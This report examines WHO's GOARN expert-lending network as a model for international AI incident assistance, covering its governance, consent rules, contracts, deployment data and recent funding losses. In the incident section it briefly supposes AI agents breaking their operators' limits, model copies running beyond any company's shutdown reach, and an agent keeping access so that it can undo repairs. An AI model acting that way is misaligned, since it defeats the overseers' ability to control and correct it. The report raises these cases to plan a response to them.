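# GOARN and deployable international expert teams as a model for AI incident assistance

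## What GOARN is and what an AI version would be for

The Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) is a group of public health institutes, universities, laboratories, aid organisations and United Nations agencies that lend experts to countries facing epidemics and other health emergencies. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates it from Geneva. When a government asks for help, WHO passes the request to the member institutions, and those with a suitable expert to spare nominate one. The experts work within the country's own response for some weeks, then return to their jobs.

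Governments may eventually want this kind of help with artificial intelligence. If an AI system disables a hospital network or breaks into a ministry's computers, officials face technical questions that few specialists can answer, and many countries may employ none of them. GOARN has spent 26 years sharing scarce experts among states that need them at short notice, so it is a reasonable place to look for practices to copy and mistakes to avoid.

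### The Geneva meeting of April 2000

WHO has worked against epidemics since the late 1940s, but for a long time they were not its main concern. According to *Hot Spots in a Wired World* (Heymann, Rodier and colleagues, 2001), the eradication of smallpox in the late 1970s encouraged WHO to move on to other priorities, and its agenda grew to nearly 50 health issues. Meanwhile, scientists were identifying about one new disease a year, and outbreaks struck most often in countries without the laboratories and epidemiologists to contain them.

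WHO could reach an outbreak quickly. It had six regional offices and 141 country offices, and it kept investigators in Geneva ready to arrive at a site within 24 hours. But it had too few people and too narrow a range of specialists for a large epidemic or for several at once. Heymann and colleagues wrote that WHO could "magnify its limited resources considerably" by linking existing networks. Both lead authors worked in WHO's communicable disease programmes and were describing their own project, so their praise for the network is somewhat less reliable than their admission that WHO lacked resources.

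Epidemic response lacked coordination as well as staff. According to WHO's *GOARN marks 25 years of advancing global health emergency preparedness and response* (2025), many organisations were already sending teams to epidemics, but nobody coordinated them, which made their combined effort less effective. It had also become clear that no single institution could cover every part of a response. This is an anniversary account by WHO that justifies its own coordinating role. Still, the two problems fit together, because the experts existed but worked for many different employers and arrived without a common plan.

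WHO therefore called a meeting in Geneva on 26–28 April 2000, which 121 representatives of 67 institutions attended. *Twenty-four years of response* (Salmon and Effler, 2025) dates the network's founding to 28 April. A working group then settled the details. Its members included the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Institutes Pasteur, Médecins Sans Frontières, UNICEF, Health Canada and national institutes from Japan, Pakistan and South Africa (WHO conference slides, 2002). The group combined government laboratories with a medical charity that often criticises governments, and the network still has that mix of members.

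The founders agreed to pool people and equipment for finding, confirming and responding to outbreaks of international importance. WHO's archived web page *Global Outbreak Alert & Response Network* lists the aims: to combat the international spread of outbreaks, to get appropriate technical help to affected states rapidly, and to contribute to long-term preparedness. WHO would coordinate the response and supply the secretariat, while a committee of partners would guide the network's development. The partners also adopted guiding principles and common protocols for matters that teams had previously handled differently, including laboratory work, patient care, security and evacuation.

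Two of these early rules matter for any imitation. Foreign teams were to support local efforts, and WHO would secure a government's agreement before mounting an international response. The protocols also set out a chain of command, partly for security. Heymann and colleagues warned that in the confusion of an outbreak, somebody might collect samples of a lethal pathogen and later use them to do harm. Experts who investigate an AI system would pose a similar risk afterwards, since they would have learned how it failed and perhaps how to make it fail again.

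The "alert" in GOARN's name refers to a second job, which was prominent at the start. In 2001 WHO sent a weekly list of suspected and confirmed outbreaks to more than 800 people across the network. It later dropped the list because the revised International Health Regulations, WHO's binding rules on detecting, reporting and responding to health emergencies, required stricter confidentiality. An AI network would copy only the lending of experts.

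### Partners, secretariat and committee

GOARN's members are institutions rather than individuals, and WHO calls them partner institutions. They include health ministries, national public health institutes, UN bodies, charities, universities and networks of laboratories. Salmon, Christopherson and Williams (2024) note in *Beyond deployments* that partners differ in capacity, technical specialty and ability to help. A national institute with a hundred field epidemiologists and a university department with two each count as one partner.

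Membership does not depend on a national government's standing with WHO either. After the United States left WHO in January 2026, California, Illinois, New York State and New York City joined GOARN (Cullinan, *WHO Welcomes US States to its Global Disease Outbreaks Network*, 2026). The New York State Health Department can now provide technical assistance through the network (Axios, *New York joins WHO network after Trump pulls U.S. from UN agency*, 2026). This is an encouraging precedent for AI because much of the expertise is in countries whose governments may not want to join an international body, and GOARN's rules let a willing institution take part anyway.

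The Operational Support Team, made up of WHO staff in Geneva and some of the regional offices, runs the network from day to day. It circulates requests to the partners and coordinates the missions.

A Steering Committee of 21 governs the network, with one representative from WHO and 20 from partner institutions, according to WHO's manual of October 2023. The committee approves the work plan, oversees working groups and decides on new members, according to GOARN's website. It works at the pace of a board, and adopted GOARN's first formal strategy, for 2022–2026, only after a global meeting of partners in 2021 (Dearing, Christopherson and colleagues, 2024, *Inaugural meeting of Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network partners from Australia*). The partners hold most of the votes on the network's direction, while WHO employs the people who make it work during an emergency. An AI network would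 need both a committee and emergency staff, and the committee would be easier to copy.

WHO says GOARN began with 60 institutions, slightly fewer than attended the Geneva meeting, and had more than 270 institutions and networks by October 2023. The total had passed 310 by April 2025, and the newest count, in WHO's *Closing health workforce gaps for emergency response* (2026), is more than 390. These totals don't show how many experts can deploy at short notice. The Western Pacific region, for example, has 94 partners, and in 2026, up to early September, they had supported nine experts on six missions.

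### Neither a standing force nor a field hospital

GOARN's experts have ordinary jobs at their home institutions, and each mission depends on an employer's willingness to release someone. This avoids the cost of a permanent corps paid to wait for emergencies, and it gives access to people who practise their specialty every day. The weakness is that in a large emergency, employers may need the same people at home.

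GOARN also differs from the emergency medical teams that travel to earthquakes, wars and epidemics. Those teams of doctors, nurses and support staff treat patients, and the larger ones bring a field hospital with its own beds, power and water. GOARN mostly supplies specialists who join the work of national staff, such as an epidemiologist to trace how a disease is spreading or an adviser on infection control in hospitals. *Strengthening regional preparedness and surge workforce* (Salmon, 2024) describes GOARN as complementing the medical teams within a wider emergency workforce. The distinction is a little blurred because GOARN partners have sometimes brought mobile laboratories.

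GOARN once deployed large numbers of foreigners across every field, but according to WHO it now brings in only the expertise that a country lacks. An AI network would more sensibly imitate the current approach, since nobody has large numbers of AI specialists to spare.

GOARN's members would probably say that it can't take on AI emergencies itself, because it is short of digital responders for its own work. WHO reported that when partners in the Western Pacific met in the Republic of Korea in 2026 to map their skills, they named cybersecurity and the resilience of critical infrastructure, including the protection of healthcare networks from digital disruption, as one of three priority areas for strengthening.

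### What a state might need after an AI incident

In this report, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm. This includes a criminal using a chatbot to help break into a bank, as well as a system doing damage with no criminal involved.

A control incident is the narrower case, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits although neither the operator nor an attacker told it to. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.

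Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable AI models. AI security institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, are government bodies that test advanced models. People from either might serve as AI responders, technical experts who would help a state or an organisation investigate, contain or recover from an AI incident.

"Help" is too vague a word to plan with, however. A government might want four different things, and they call for different people.

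How hard it is to stop an AI system depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the servers of its developer or a cloud company, staff there can shut it down, and an outside expert can do little more than tell the government whom to call and what to ask for. If somebody has obtained a copy of the model and is running it on machines in several countries, no single company can switch it off. Responders then have to find those machines and get their owners' cooperation or a court order to shut them down.

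**Investigating what happened.** Investigators have to reconstruct what the system did, in what order, and which other systems it touched. Much of the evidence is in logs, the records computers keep of their own activity, which may be split among the developer, the business that deployed the system and the victim. Investigators also have to establish whether a person gave the instructions, because that determines whether the police should look for a culprit, the developer should look for a fault, or, as may be true in many cases, both. Of the four kinds of help, this is the closest to what an epidemiologist does on a GOARN mission, and it probably has the greatest need for people who understand how AI models behave.

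**Restoring damaged systems** is mostly ordinary cybersecurity work, such as rebuilding servers, replacing stolen passwords and checking that backups are clean. Commercial firms and national cyber agencies do it routinely. An AI specialist would mainly help decide when it is safe to reconnect the systems, because an AI agent that still has access somewhere could undo the repair.

**Explaining technical findings to officials.** A minister may have to decide within hours whether to order a shutdown, warn neighbouring states or tell the public that the danger has passed, and the only information available may be a report from the company whose product caused the incident. One or two independent people who can read that report and say which of its claims the evidence supports would help a great deal. They might not need access to the model. This seems to be the least ambitious of the four tasks,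 and a small roster of people vetted in advance for emergencies could plausibly take it on first.

Could institutions that employ AI experts pool them, as health institutions did in 2000, and send them to a state that asks for help? GOARN's founders had some advantages that an AI network would lack. Their institutions were already sending teams abroad, so the task in Geneva was to coordinate those teams. They also had WHO to do the coordinating, with its country offices and long-standing relations with health ministries. AI has no obvious counterpart to WHO.

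Access to the evidence may be harder still. A frontier developer owns its model and holds many of the records of what the model did, so a team with the full consent of the requesting state could still need the company's permission to examine them. In an Ebola outbreak, a laboratory team invited by a government can take a sample from a patient and study it without such permission, because no company owns the virus.

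## How a government's request becomes a team in the field

GOARN sends an expert abroad only after a government has accepted help and the expert's employer has agreed to lend them. The network's 2020 operations manual lists the steps in order: the first alert, the request, offers, screening, a technical review, clearance by WHO's country office, the contract, the briefing, deployment, debriefing and closure of the mission. In October 2023 WHO was still referring its staff to version 3.5 of the manual, although a few details have changed over the years.

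Manuals and contract terms are good evidence of who should decide what. But only deployment records and participants' accounts can show whether busy staff follow the steps in a large epidemic, or how many days pass between a request and a team's arrival.

### The alert and the government's consent

The first news of an outbreak may come from the government itself. WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* require each state to keep an office, the National IHR Focal Point, that WHO can reach at all times. (GOARN's partner institutions have separate focal points, who handle offers of staff.) The state must assess health events on its territory and, within 24 hours of the assessment, notify WHO of any that may be a public health emergency of international concern. That is the formal term for an event serious enough to endanger other countries and call for a coordinated response.

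WHO also hears of outbreaks from unofficial sources. It must ask the government to verify such a report before acting on it, and the government then has 24 hours to reply and share the information it has. WHO may keep its source confidential only where that is "duly justified", so a doctor who reports an outbreak that her government is hiding can't be certain of anonymity.

WHO then assesses the risk and raises an alert if warranted. Nobody has asked for staff yet, but partner institutions may already know that a request is likely. GIC's *GOARN*, a summary by a Japanese partner, lists a weekly coordination call and the monitoring of open sources among the ways the network exchanges information. An institution that follows the call has some time to consider whom it could spare.

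If the government asks for help, Article 13 of the Regulations obliges WHO to collaborate in the response. WHO must provide technical guidance and assistance, assess whether the control measures are working and, "when necessary", mobilise international teams of experts to work on site. WHO could decide that advice is enough, so a request doesn't necessarily entitle the government to a team. GOARN, which Article 13 doesn't mention, is one way WHO can meet the obligation.

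Even if a government hasn't asked for help, Article 10 requires WHO to offer its collaboration as soon as it learns of an event that may be an international emergency, before anyone has declared one. The offer can include international help with an assessment on site, and WHO must share the information behind the offer if the government wants to see it. Once WHO's Director-General has declared an emergency, Article 13 allows WHO to offer further assistance, including an assessment of how severe the international risk is. If the government accepts an offer, WHO has the same duty to help as if the government had requested it. Officials therefore don't have to ask first, which may matter to a minister who doesn't want to be seen seeking foreign help.

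If the government refuses, WHO can't send a team. Article 3 affirms the sovereign right of states to make and carry out their own health policies, and neither Article 10 nor Article 13 gives WHO a right of entry. China used this freedom to delay during the SARS outbreak of 2003.

WHO's main way to put pressure on a state that refuses is to tell other governments about the event. Article 10 used to say that WHO "may" share what it knows after a refusal if the size of the risk justifies it, and the amended text says that it "should". WHO has to take the refusing state's views into account and keep encouraging it to accept. The change makes it harder for WHO to defend staying silent, but "should" is weaker than "must", and a Director-General who fears losing a government's cooperation altogether could still withhold the information.

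A government that refuses help can't veto the declaration of an emergency. The Director-General has to consult it, but if they still disagree after 48 hours, the Director-General can declare one anyway after hearing from a committee of outside experts. The declaration comes with a new offer of help, which the government can again refuse.

The amended text has been in force since 19 September 2025 and applies to 182 of the 196 states party to the Regulations, according to WHO's treaty page, *International Health Regulations*. The other 14 presumably remain under an earlier version.

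The Regulations require WHO to respond, but they require much less of the states that might lend experts. Under Article 13, states "should" support WHO's response activities as far as possible when WHO asks. A paragraph added in 2024 is stronger. Under it, states "shall undertake" to assist each other and WHO, but only subject to their own laws and available resources. Two of its three examples concern access to health products such as vaccines. Nothing in the article obliges a university or a public health institute to release an epidemiologist, so the supply of people remains voluntary.

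GOARN was five years old when WHO's member states agreed on the 2005 International Health Regulations. An AI network could probably start the same way, by consent alone, and gain a treaty later if governments found one useful.

### From the request to a chosen expert

Once a health ministry has asked WHO for GOARN's help, the focal points of all partner institutions receive a request for assistance. The request states what expertise the response needs, where, for how long and in which languages.

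*IOA Network Session* (Loi, 2025) describes what the focal point does next. Loi is GOARN's operations manager, so this is the procedure as those in charge understand it. The focal point reviews the request, circulates it to colleagues, and looks for someone who fits the job, speaks the language and can stay long enough. The focal point then uploads an offer and a CV to the GOARN Knowledge Platform, the network's online system for matching experts to missions.

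WHO accepts offers only through the platform. WHO's *Important information on Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) Missions* (2018), a guide for prospective experts, asks them not to email the support team. Under that guide, experts could enter their own offers, whereas in Loi's account the focal point does so. In both accounts, only people affiliated with a partner institution can go, so even an experienced retired virologist would first need a partner to take her on.

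The Operational Support Team screens the offers against the essential criteria in the request. WHO tells people not to apply if they fail any of these criteria, for instance because they don't speak the required language. The candidates then go through a technical review, and WHO's office in the affected country has to clear them.

According to Loi, the requesting state's authorities make the final choice of expert from the offers. The support team sends suitable candidates to WHO's regional or country office, which shares them with the ministry. The government therefore consents twice, first to receiving help and then to a named person. This should make it easier for a foreign expert to gain the trust of national staff. It could also let a ministry turn down someone known for asking awkward questions, and people outside the process might not find out.

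A typical mission is small. In April 2017 GOARN asked for help with an outbreak of acute watery diarrhoea in Ethiopia, and the UK Public Health Rapid Support Team, which exists to respond to outbreaks, sent two epidemiologists and a case management specialist for four weeks. In *GOARN Deployments*, the team's operations manager, Carmichael (2021), counted only 12 GOARN deployments since 2017, a few a year, and said that most of the team's deployments went through the network.

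GOARN starts a new search for each mission. This suits a network of employed specialists, because a focal point knows who is free this month and a central list would soon be out of date. But the search starts only after the emergency has begun. A roster of people whose employers had already agreed to release them would save time if somebody kept it current.

### A contract for one dollar

The chosen expert receives a confirmation email, and WHO assigns a member of its personnel staff to handle the case. Before leaving, the expert has to have a medical check, complete an online course for the mission and take two online UN security courses. The UN's security department also has to clear the journey. Carmichael warned colleagues that the paperwork was considerable and that nobody could travel before signing the contract.

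The contract is WHO's standard one for short-term consultants, except that WHO pays no fee and the contract has a nominal value of one US dollar. WHO uses it to bring the expert under its health insurance and the UN's security arrangements, which a volunteer without a contract would lack. The home institution keeps paying the expert's salary and has to cover their absence. WHO's 2018 terms divide the other costs as follows.

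| Cost | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Salary and benefits | Home institution |
| The expert's usual health and accident insurance | Home institution |
| Covering the expert's normal work | Home institution |
| Economy air fare and other required travel | WHO |
| Hotel, food and local transport | WHO, through a daily allowance |
| Basic insurance for the mission | WHO, at $1.30 a day |
| Extra insurance for ordinary illness | The expert, if wanted, at $3.21 a day |

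The basic insurance pays up to $50,000 for each accident or emergency illness. At most $10,000 of that can go towards evacuation, and an air ambulance from a remote district could easily cost more. If the expert dies in an accident, the insurer pays about $437,000, three times the annual pensionable pay of a fairly senior WHO official in 2017. The policy's war and terrorism cover excludes nuclear, chemical and biological risks. The expert depends on the employer's own policy for anything beyond these limits, so employers with good insurance can lend people more safely.

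The expert's salary is probably the largest cost of most missions, and WHO doesn't refund it. This keeps GOARN cheap for WHO and the requesting state, and ensures that participating institutions want to take part. But it favours institutions with money for international work. A national institute with a deployment budget can easily spare an epidemiologist for six weeks, while a provincial hospital may have to pay a substitute or leave the post empty. According to *Outbreak response capacity of the Global Outbreak Alert*, partners in two WHO regions suggested financial subsidies to make deployment easier, as well as mentors for less experienced staff.

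In its 2018 guide, WHO wrote that deployments usually lasted four to six weeks and that longer stays were often preferable. By October 2023 it had changed the range to four to eight weeks, or longer if the expert's employer agrees. An expert needs some days to learn how the local response works, so the handover takes up a large part of a short mission. But each additional week makes it harder for an employer to agree.

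GOARN also lends people to WHO's headquarters during emergencies, under a different contract, as temporary advisers. They normally serve for up to 60 days, and exceptionally for 90 days within a 180-day period. The manager of the emergency response or a department director in Geneva must approve each posting after an assessment of whether WHO needs it.

### Working under the ministry and WHO

WHO briefs the expert before arrival in the country, where the expert joins its team. The health ministry leads the response. The WHO Representative, who heads the country office, or a team leader supervises the expert's work. WHO requires the home institution to accept this arrangement and a code of conduct in advance. During the mission, the expert reports through the WHO office and must put its procedures ahead of the employer's.

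One organisation pays the expert, another supervises the work and a third leads the whole operation. This works because the employer stops directing the expert during the mission. Otherwise a government would have to deal with a separate chain of command for each foreign institute, which is close to the situation GOARN's founders wanted to end. The 2018 terms contain no rule for disagreements between the ministry and WHO, for example over whether to publish a rise in cases. The expert would presumably have to leave the argument to the WHO Representative.

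Experts also give up some freedom to publish. They need clearance for any scientific paper or abstract from the team managing the emergency in the country, WHO's headquarters and GOARN's support team. WHO "strongly" recommends clearance for press releases and social media posts but does not require it. Without a clearance rule, governments would have good reason to fear that invited experts would publish the country's data before the country did.

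The operations manual classifies information as confidential, restricted or public. The restricted class is useful for mission reports, which the ministry, WHO staff at all levels and GOARN's partners can typically read. Institutions that had nobody on the mission can therefore learn from it without the reports being open to everyone.

The Regulations also limit how WHO may share what a government tells it. Under Article 11, WHO may use a state's notification to verify and assess the event and to arrange help. Unless the state agrees, however, WHO may not make the information generally available to other states until one of several conditions is met. The main ones are that the Director-General has declared an emergency, that WHO has confirmed international spread, that control measures are unlikely to succeed, or that the state lacks the capacity to stop the disease spreading. WHO may inform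 the public only if information about the event is already circulating and people need an authoritative account. A government can therefore report early without immediately setting off travel bans, but neighbouring countries may learn of a danger some days later than they would like.

Membership rules also protect information, though less directly. Institutions can normally join GOARN only if they can support outbreak response and are not-for-profit. WHO's guide doesn't explain the second condition, but a company that sells tests or vaccines would have an obvious interest in a country's outbreak data and in meeting the officials who buy such products. The same condition would exclude most frontier developers from an AI network. Each member must also name at least one focal point. Under the 2020 manual, the network's manager admitted new members, but the Steering Committee has since taken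 over that task.

### Help without travel

Some experts work entirely from home. Carmichael counted remote deployments alongside in-person ones in 2021, when the pandemic had made travel difficult. During a measles outbreak in Mongolia in 2025, GOARN provided clinical support remotely at first and then support in the country, according to WHO's *goarn timeline*. Starting remotely seems sensible even when a team is going to travel, since doctors can discuss severe cases by video while the visas and the contract are being prepared.

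Partners can also provide laboratory equipment, tools for field teams and technical advice, according to GIC. CDC reports that GOARN's 2022–2026 strategy puts more emphasis on making such resources available in addition to staff.

Remote work is easier for employers, who may be able to spare a specialist for two hours a day but not full-time for six weeks. Partners said that being able to provide support remotely would also help them take part. Remote work suits data analysis and advice on individual patients, but it suits infection control much less, because an adviser has to see how a ward handles its waste and protective clothing. It also gives experts fewer chances to get to know national colleagues.

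An expert working from abroad also needs the government's consent to receive a copy of its data or log in remotely, and a government that would welcome a visitor might refuse both. Travel largely avoids this problem because a visiting expert can use records on the ministry's own computers.

### Coming home

At the end of the mission, the expert writes a report and takes part in a debriefing, and the home institution has to allow time for both. WHO can then close the mission. The incident manager, who is in charge of the emergency response in the country, has to clear the report before the expert sends it to the Operational Support Team.

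This order of clearance makes the reports less useful as evidence. The incident manager reviews an account of an operation he or she ran, and an expert who hopes to deploy again has little reason to insist on harsh criticism of late supplies or poor leadership. The debriefing may produce franker comments, since people often say things they wouldn't write in a document for the ministry.

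## What deployment records and partner surveys show

WHO keeps records of GOARN missions on the Knowledge Platform. The fullest published count comes from Salmon and Effler, who analysed these records from the network's founding in April 2000 to the end of 2024. Salmon works for WHO in Manila and Effler for the University of Western Australia.

### Thirteen people on an average day

Over those 24 years and eight months, GOARN sent 3,635 experts to 184 operations in 118 countries and areas. They spent about 121,000 person-days on mission.

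On average, a deployment lasted about 33 days, and an operation used about 20 experts for 660 person-days. GOARN began seven or eight operations a year and had 13 people deployed worldwide on an average day. That is few for a network with more than 310 partners, although some partners also contribute in ways this count leaves out, such as running training courses.

The figure of 33 days is based on each of the 3,635 experts going once. Some people went on several missions, so if 3,635 is the number of different people, there were more deployments than that and they were shorter on average, perhaps 28 days.

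Operations also differ in size more than the averages suggest. Salmon and Effler report how many people GOARN sent to each of its 18 operations in WHO's Western Pacific region, which includes China, Japan, Australia and the Pacific islands. The average was 16 people, but 14 of the operations involved fewer than ten. Four large operations accounted for about 80% of everyone sent: SARS in 2003, bird flu in Viet Nam in 2004, a disaster in the Philippines in 2013 and COVID-19. GOARN usually has to find only a handful of specialists, but every few years it needs dozens.

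WHO's totals don't quite agree. *Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network deployments during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Salmon, Brinkwirth and colleagues, 2024) gave an earlier count of 3,573 experts and about 122,000 days in the field. The later count has 62 more experts but about 1,000 fewer days, which can't be right unless somebody corrected or reclassified old records in between. For GOARN's 25th anniversary, WHO gave a total of 114 countries, four fewer than Salmon and Effler. These differences are too small to change the general picture, but they are a reason not to read much into small year-to-year changes.

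### The Western Pacific in detail

Salmon and Effler give a full breakdown only for deployments to, from or within the Western Pacific. These 408 deployments involved 349 people. Experts from other regions made 182 of them, and experts from the Western Pacific made 226, including 120 to other parts of the world.

Half of the deployments (204) were for epidemiology and surveillance, which means finding cases, tracing how they are connected and tracking the outbreak's course. Laboratory work was second, with 53. Salmon and Effler describe these as the kinds of expertise that countries requested most, but they counted the people sent, not the requests. A request for a logistics specialist that no partner could fill would be missing from the total. They also found comparatively few deployments in logistics, coordination and risk communication (advising the public about a danger), but it is unclear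 from these records whether countries requested fewer of these specialists or partners had fewer to offer.

Deployments were short. The median was 27 days, and half lasted between 16 and 42 days.

Only 40 of the 349 people deployed more than once, and no one deployed more than six times. GOARN has therefore drawn on a fairly wide group, which protects it against losing any one person. But it also means that on most missions the expert had probably never worked through GOARN before, and had to learn WHO's procedures while learning about the local outbreak.

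### Ten institutions sent more than half

Sixty-four partners supplied the 408 deployments, very unevenly.

| Partner | Deployments, 2000–2024 |
|---|---|
| WHO's Western Pacific office | 39 |
| US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 38 |
| Australian network of field epidemiology graduates | 30 |
| National Institute of Infectious Diseases, Japan | 26 |
| GOARN secretariat, Geneva | 24 |
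| National Centre for Epidemiology and Population Health, Australia | 15 |
| Tuberculosis and infectious disease division, Japan's health ministry | 14 |
| National University of Singapore | 14 |
| Germany's Robert Koch Institute | 14 |
| Canada's national public health agency | 13 |
| The other 54 partners together | 181 |

The ten largest suppliers account for 56% of the deployments, and 20 partners sent only one person each in 24 years. These figures leave out partners that never sent anyone. Australia supplied more experts than any other country in the data, but Dearing and colleagues found that only 18 of its 25 partners had ever offered anyone and only 15 had ever deployed anyone. Some of the ten that had not deployed anyone may have joined too recently to have had much of a chance.

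WHO itself provided 69 of the 408 deployments, or 17%, through its regional offices, the GOARN secretariat and its logistics staff, so the partners contributed less than the total suggests. All 39 deployments that Salmon and Effler list under the Philippines, for example, came from WHO's regional office in Manila. WHO's share is a little surprising, because it founded GOARN to make up for having too few people of its own. The WHO staff may have gone as coordinators.

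This concentration has advantages, because institutions that frequently deploy staff know the paperwork and have managers who are used to losing a colleague for a month. Salmon and Effler credit GOARN's record partly to a core of active and reliable partners. But concentration also means that a single government's decision can remove a large part of the supply of experts.

### The American withdrawal

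In January 2025 the US government ordered CDC staff to stop communicating with WHO. Formal withdrawal required a year's notice, but the ban took effect immediately, with no transition, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. At the time, CDC was working with WHO on outbreaks of mpox in parts of Africa and of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, in Tanzania.

GOARN's experts work under WHO contracts, so a CDC epidemiologist could hardly have joined a mission without violating the order. In the Western Pacific data, CDC supplied about a fifth of the experts from outside the region. CDC's share of GOARN's deployments to Africa or Latin America could differ.

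The United States completed its withdrawal on 22 January 2026. By then CDC also had fewer people to lend. Its Global Health Center had lost its director and some other employees in the 2025 staffing cuts, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Whether CDC still takes part in GOARN is unclear. The US health department said that it had suspended or ended "hundreds" of engagements with WHO, so some may continue. The New American's *States Join WHO Network; CDC-WHO Cooperation Continues Despite U.S. Withdrawal* (2026) pointed out that CDC's website still described its work through GOARN after the withdrawal. The magazine is strongly hostile to WHO and wanted to show that the withdrawal was incomplete. The web page may be out of date, so it is weak evidence that CDC still sends staff.

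After the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) declared an Ebola epidemic in May 2026, CDC said it would use staff from its offices already in the region and send more support from its Atlanta headquarters (Regan, 2026, *Global scramble to contain new Ebola outbreak*). So American experts still help with foreign outbreaks, but a government that wants them may now have to arrange this with the US government separately. The US has been signing health memorandums directly with other governments, and Cullinan reported that it had 16 by February 2026, all with African countries. Countries without one may find it harder to get American experts. Papua New Guinea, which a European Commission report lists among the places most at risk of outbreaks, is one of these countries.

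The four American state and city health departments that joined GOARN in early 2026 are unlikely to replace CDC soon. They have laboratories and many skilled staff, but their main duty is to their own residents. Salmon and colleagues found that partners with an international mandate were better equipped to propose experts and support them during a mission.

### Cuts at WHO

The loss of American money has also weakened WHO, which runs GOARN. WHO cut its base budget for 2026–2027 by 21%, from a planned $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by mid-2026, according to *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026). In a letter quoted in Devex's *WHO anticipates losing some 600 staff in Geneva*, the Director-General told staff to expect about 600 departures at the Geneva headquarters, where most of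 GOARN's Operational Support Team works. Neither source reports how many posts the support team lost.

The balance of WHO's emergency fund may matter more for a particular outbreak. WHO draws on its Contingency Fund for Emergencies in the first days of a response, before donors have sent money. By May 2026 the fund held less than $20 million, against a target of $100 million. Even when a partner pays an epidemiologist's salary, WHO spends several thousand dollars on flights and allowances.

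The cuts could also make WHO use GOARN more. With fewer epidemiologists of its own, WHO would have more reason to borrow other organisations' experts, particularly when somebody else pays them. But it needs staff to write the requests, screen the offers and arrange the contracts, and it could easily cut those posts first because few people would notice between emergencies. The independent committee that oversees WHO's emergency programme warned that WHO risked repeating the mistake it made after the 2008 financial crisis, when it gave emergency teams a lower priority.

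### When every country needs its own experts

The COVID-19 pandemic was the hardest test of GOARN's method of borrowing staff, because the countries that lend experts were short of them at home. Salmon and colleagues studied deployments to and within the Western Pacific from January 2020 to May 2023. They took their figures from the Knowledge Platform and grouped experts' comments from post-mission debriefings by theme. Their affiliations include GOARN's own teams at WHO in Manila and Geneva.

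GOARN sent 72 experts on 89 COVID-19 missions to 12 countries and areas. Together they spent 4,558 days in the field, so on an average day fewer than four were working in a region of 1.9 billion people. Papua New Guinea received the most deployments (29), followed by the Philippines (22) and China (19). The missions to China included two joint investigations with Chinese scientists, the second of which examined the origin of the virus.

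GOARN deployed 249 experts worldwide for COVID-19 over the same period, or about 75 a year, compared with a long-run average of about 147 a year for all emergencies. Its total during the pandemic was higher than 75 a year because it was also sending people to other outbreaks, but deployments clearly didn't rise in proportion to the scale of the largest health emergency in its history.

Salmon and Effler's figures show that GOARN kept working during COVID-19, but its Western Pacific partners almost stopped sending people outside the region. They had sent 54 people to help with the West African Ebola epidemic, which didn't reach the Western Pacific. For the global COVID-19 response, they sent two people outside the region, and one more to help with vaccination in Africa. They sent 39 people to countries within the region, and institutions elsewhere sent 47.

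Difficulty travelling was one of two causes that are hard to separate. GOARN made 24 deployments to the region in the first three months of 2020 and only two in the next three, when governments had closed their borders. Experts also faced cancelled flights, slow visas and changing quarantine rules, and sometimes tested positive just before leaving.

The other cause was demand at home. Partners would normally have sent senior experts, but these experts had to stay and work on their own countries' responses, so GOARN had to deploy some people with very little international field experience. Partners kept proposing volunteers, but many didn't meet the minimum requirements, for example because they had never worked in an international outbreak team. Anyone who counted only the offers might therefore have overestimated the network's capacity. Salmon and colleagues thought that junior staff might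 have seen a long emergency as a chance to gain experience.

The missions also grew longer as employers became less able to spare people. The median mission lasted 36 days, and one expert stayed in Papua New Guinea for at least 139. Longer stays helped experts understand local conditions and gain the trust of national staff, but ruled out many candidates who could have gone for a month.

Some of the lost supply was avoidable, since a number of focal points didn't realise that GOARN was still sending people abroad, and WHO had to contact partners repeatedly to explain how deployment worked. Salmon and colleagues recommended regular refresher sessions and suggested that each partner keep its own list of experts ready to deploy. They also recommended pairing junior experts in the field with senior ones working remotely. GOARN had already tried this once, when an experienced colleague remotely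 supported two experts who travelled to Micronesia and the Marshall Islands.

An AI network would suffer less from closed borders, because its experts could do much of their work remotely, but the shortage of senior people could be worse. Diseases take weeks or months to spread, so in early 2020 partners still had some time to lend staff before their own hospitals filled. If a fault in a widely used AI model caused failures in 30 countries on the same day, every AI security institute would be busy at home. A pooling arrangement works best when emergencies strike its members at different times, so its founders would have to say in advance who gets help first when many members need it at once.

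### What partners say about releasing staff

Deployment records don't show why so many partners never send anyone, so researchers asked the partners. For *Outbreak response capacity of the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network* (2024), Parry, Campbell and colleagues held two online discussions in May 2022 with 66 people from partner institutions in the Western Pacific. They used the concerns raised there to write a questionnaire, which they sent in July to the focal points of all 85 partners in the Western Pacific and South-East Asia regions. Each institution could answer once, and 47 (55%) did. The response rate was 77% in South-East Asia and 48% in the Western Pacific.

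Of the 47 institutions that responded, 21 said they had deployed someone through GOARN since joining, and 19 said they could deploy someone immediately if asked. The first number might be slightly too low, because one person answered for each institution and may not have known of a mission 15 years earlier. The second is probably too high, because nobody tested whether the 19 could send someone, and institutions interested in GOARN were presumably more likely to respond. If none of the institutions that didn't respond could have deployed someone immediately, the true share was 22% rather than 40%.

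Partners described several obstacles to deploying experts. Some had too few people with outbreak training. Others had trouble with funding, contracts or human resources departments, or took so long to approve a deployment that the emergency could end first. Experts had families and routine work, and found the requested missions too long. Two years into the pandemic, partners again cited competing needs at home.

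GOARN leaves it to home institutions to pay deployed staff and cover for them while they are away. Asked how their institutions enable staff to deploy, 38% of survey respondents mentioned continued pay, 36% leave, and 19% a replacement for the absent employee. Thirty per cent had no strategy. Some respondents may have thought continued pay too obvious to mention, and others had never needed a policy. Even so, many partners seem to have joined without making the arrangements that membership requires.

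This may be because many institutions join for other reasons. Three-quarters of respondents named training as a motive for taking part, 72% named contact with other partners, and 64% named international deployment. A trained epidemiologist is useful at home even if she never goes abroad, but anyone who estimates GOARN's capacity from its membership list will overestimate it.

Two-thirds of respondents were interested in remote deployment. Parry and colleagues thought universities in particular might have people willing to go whom GOARN hadn't yet identified.

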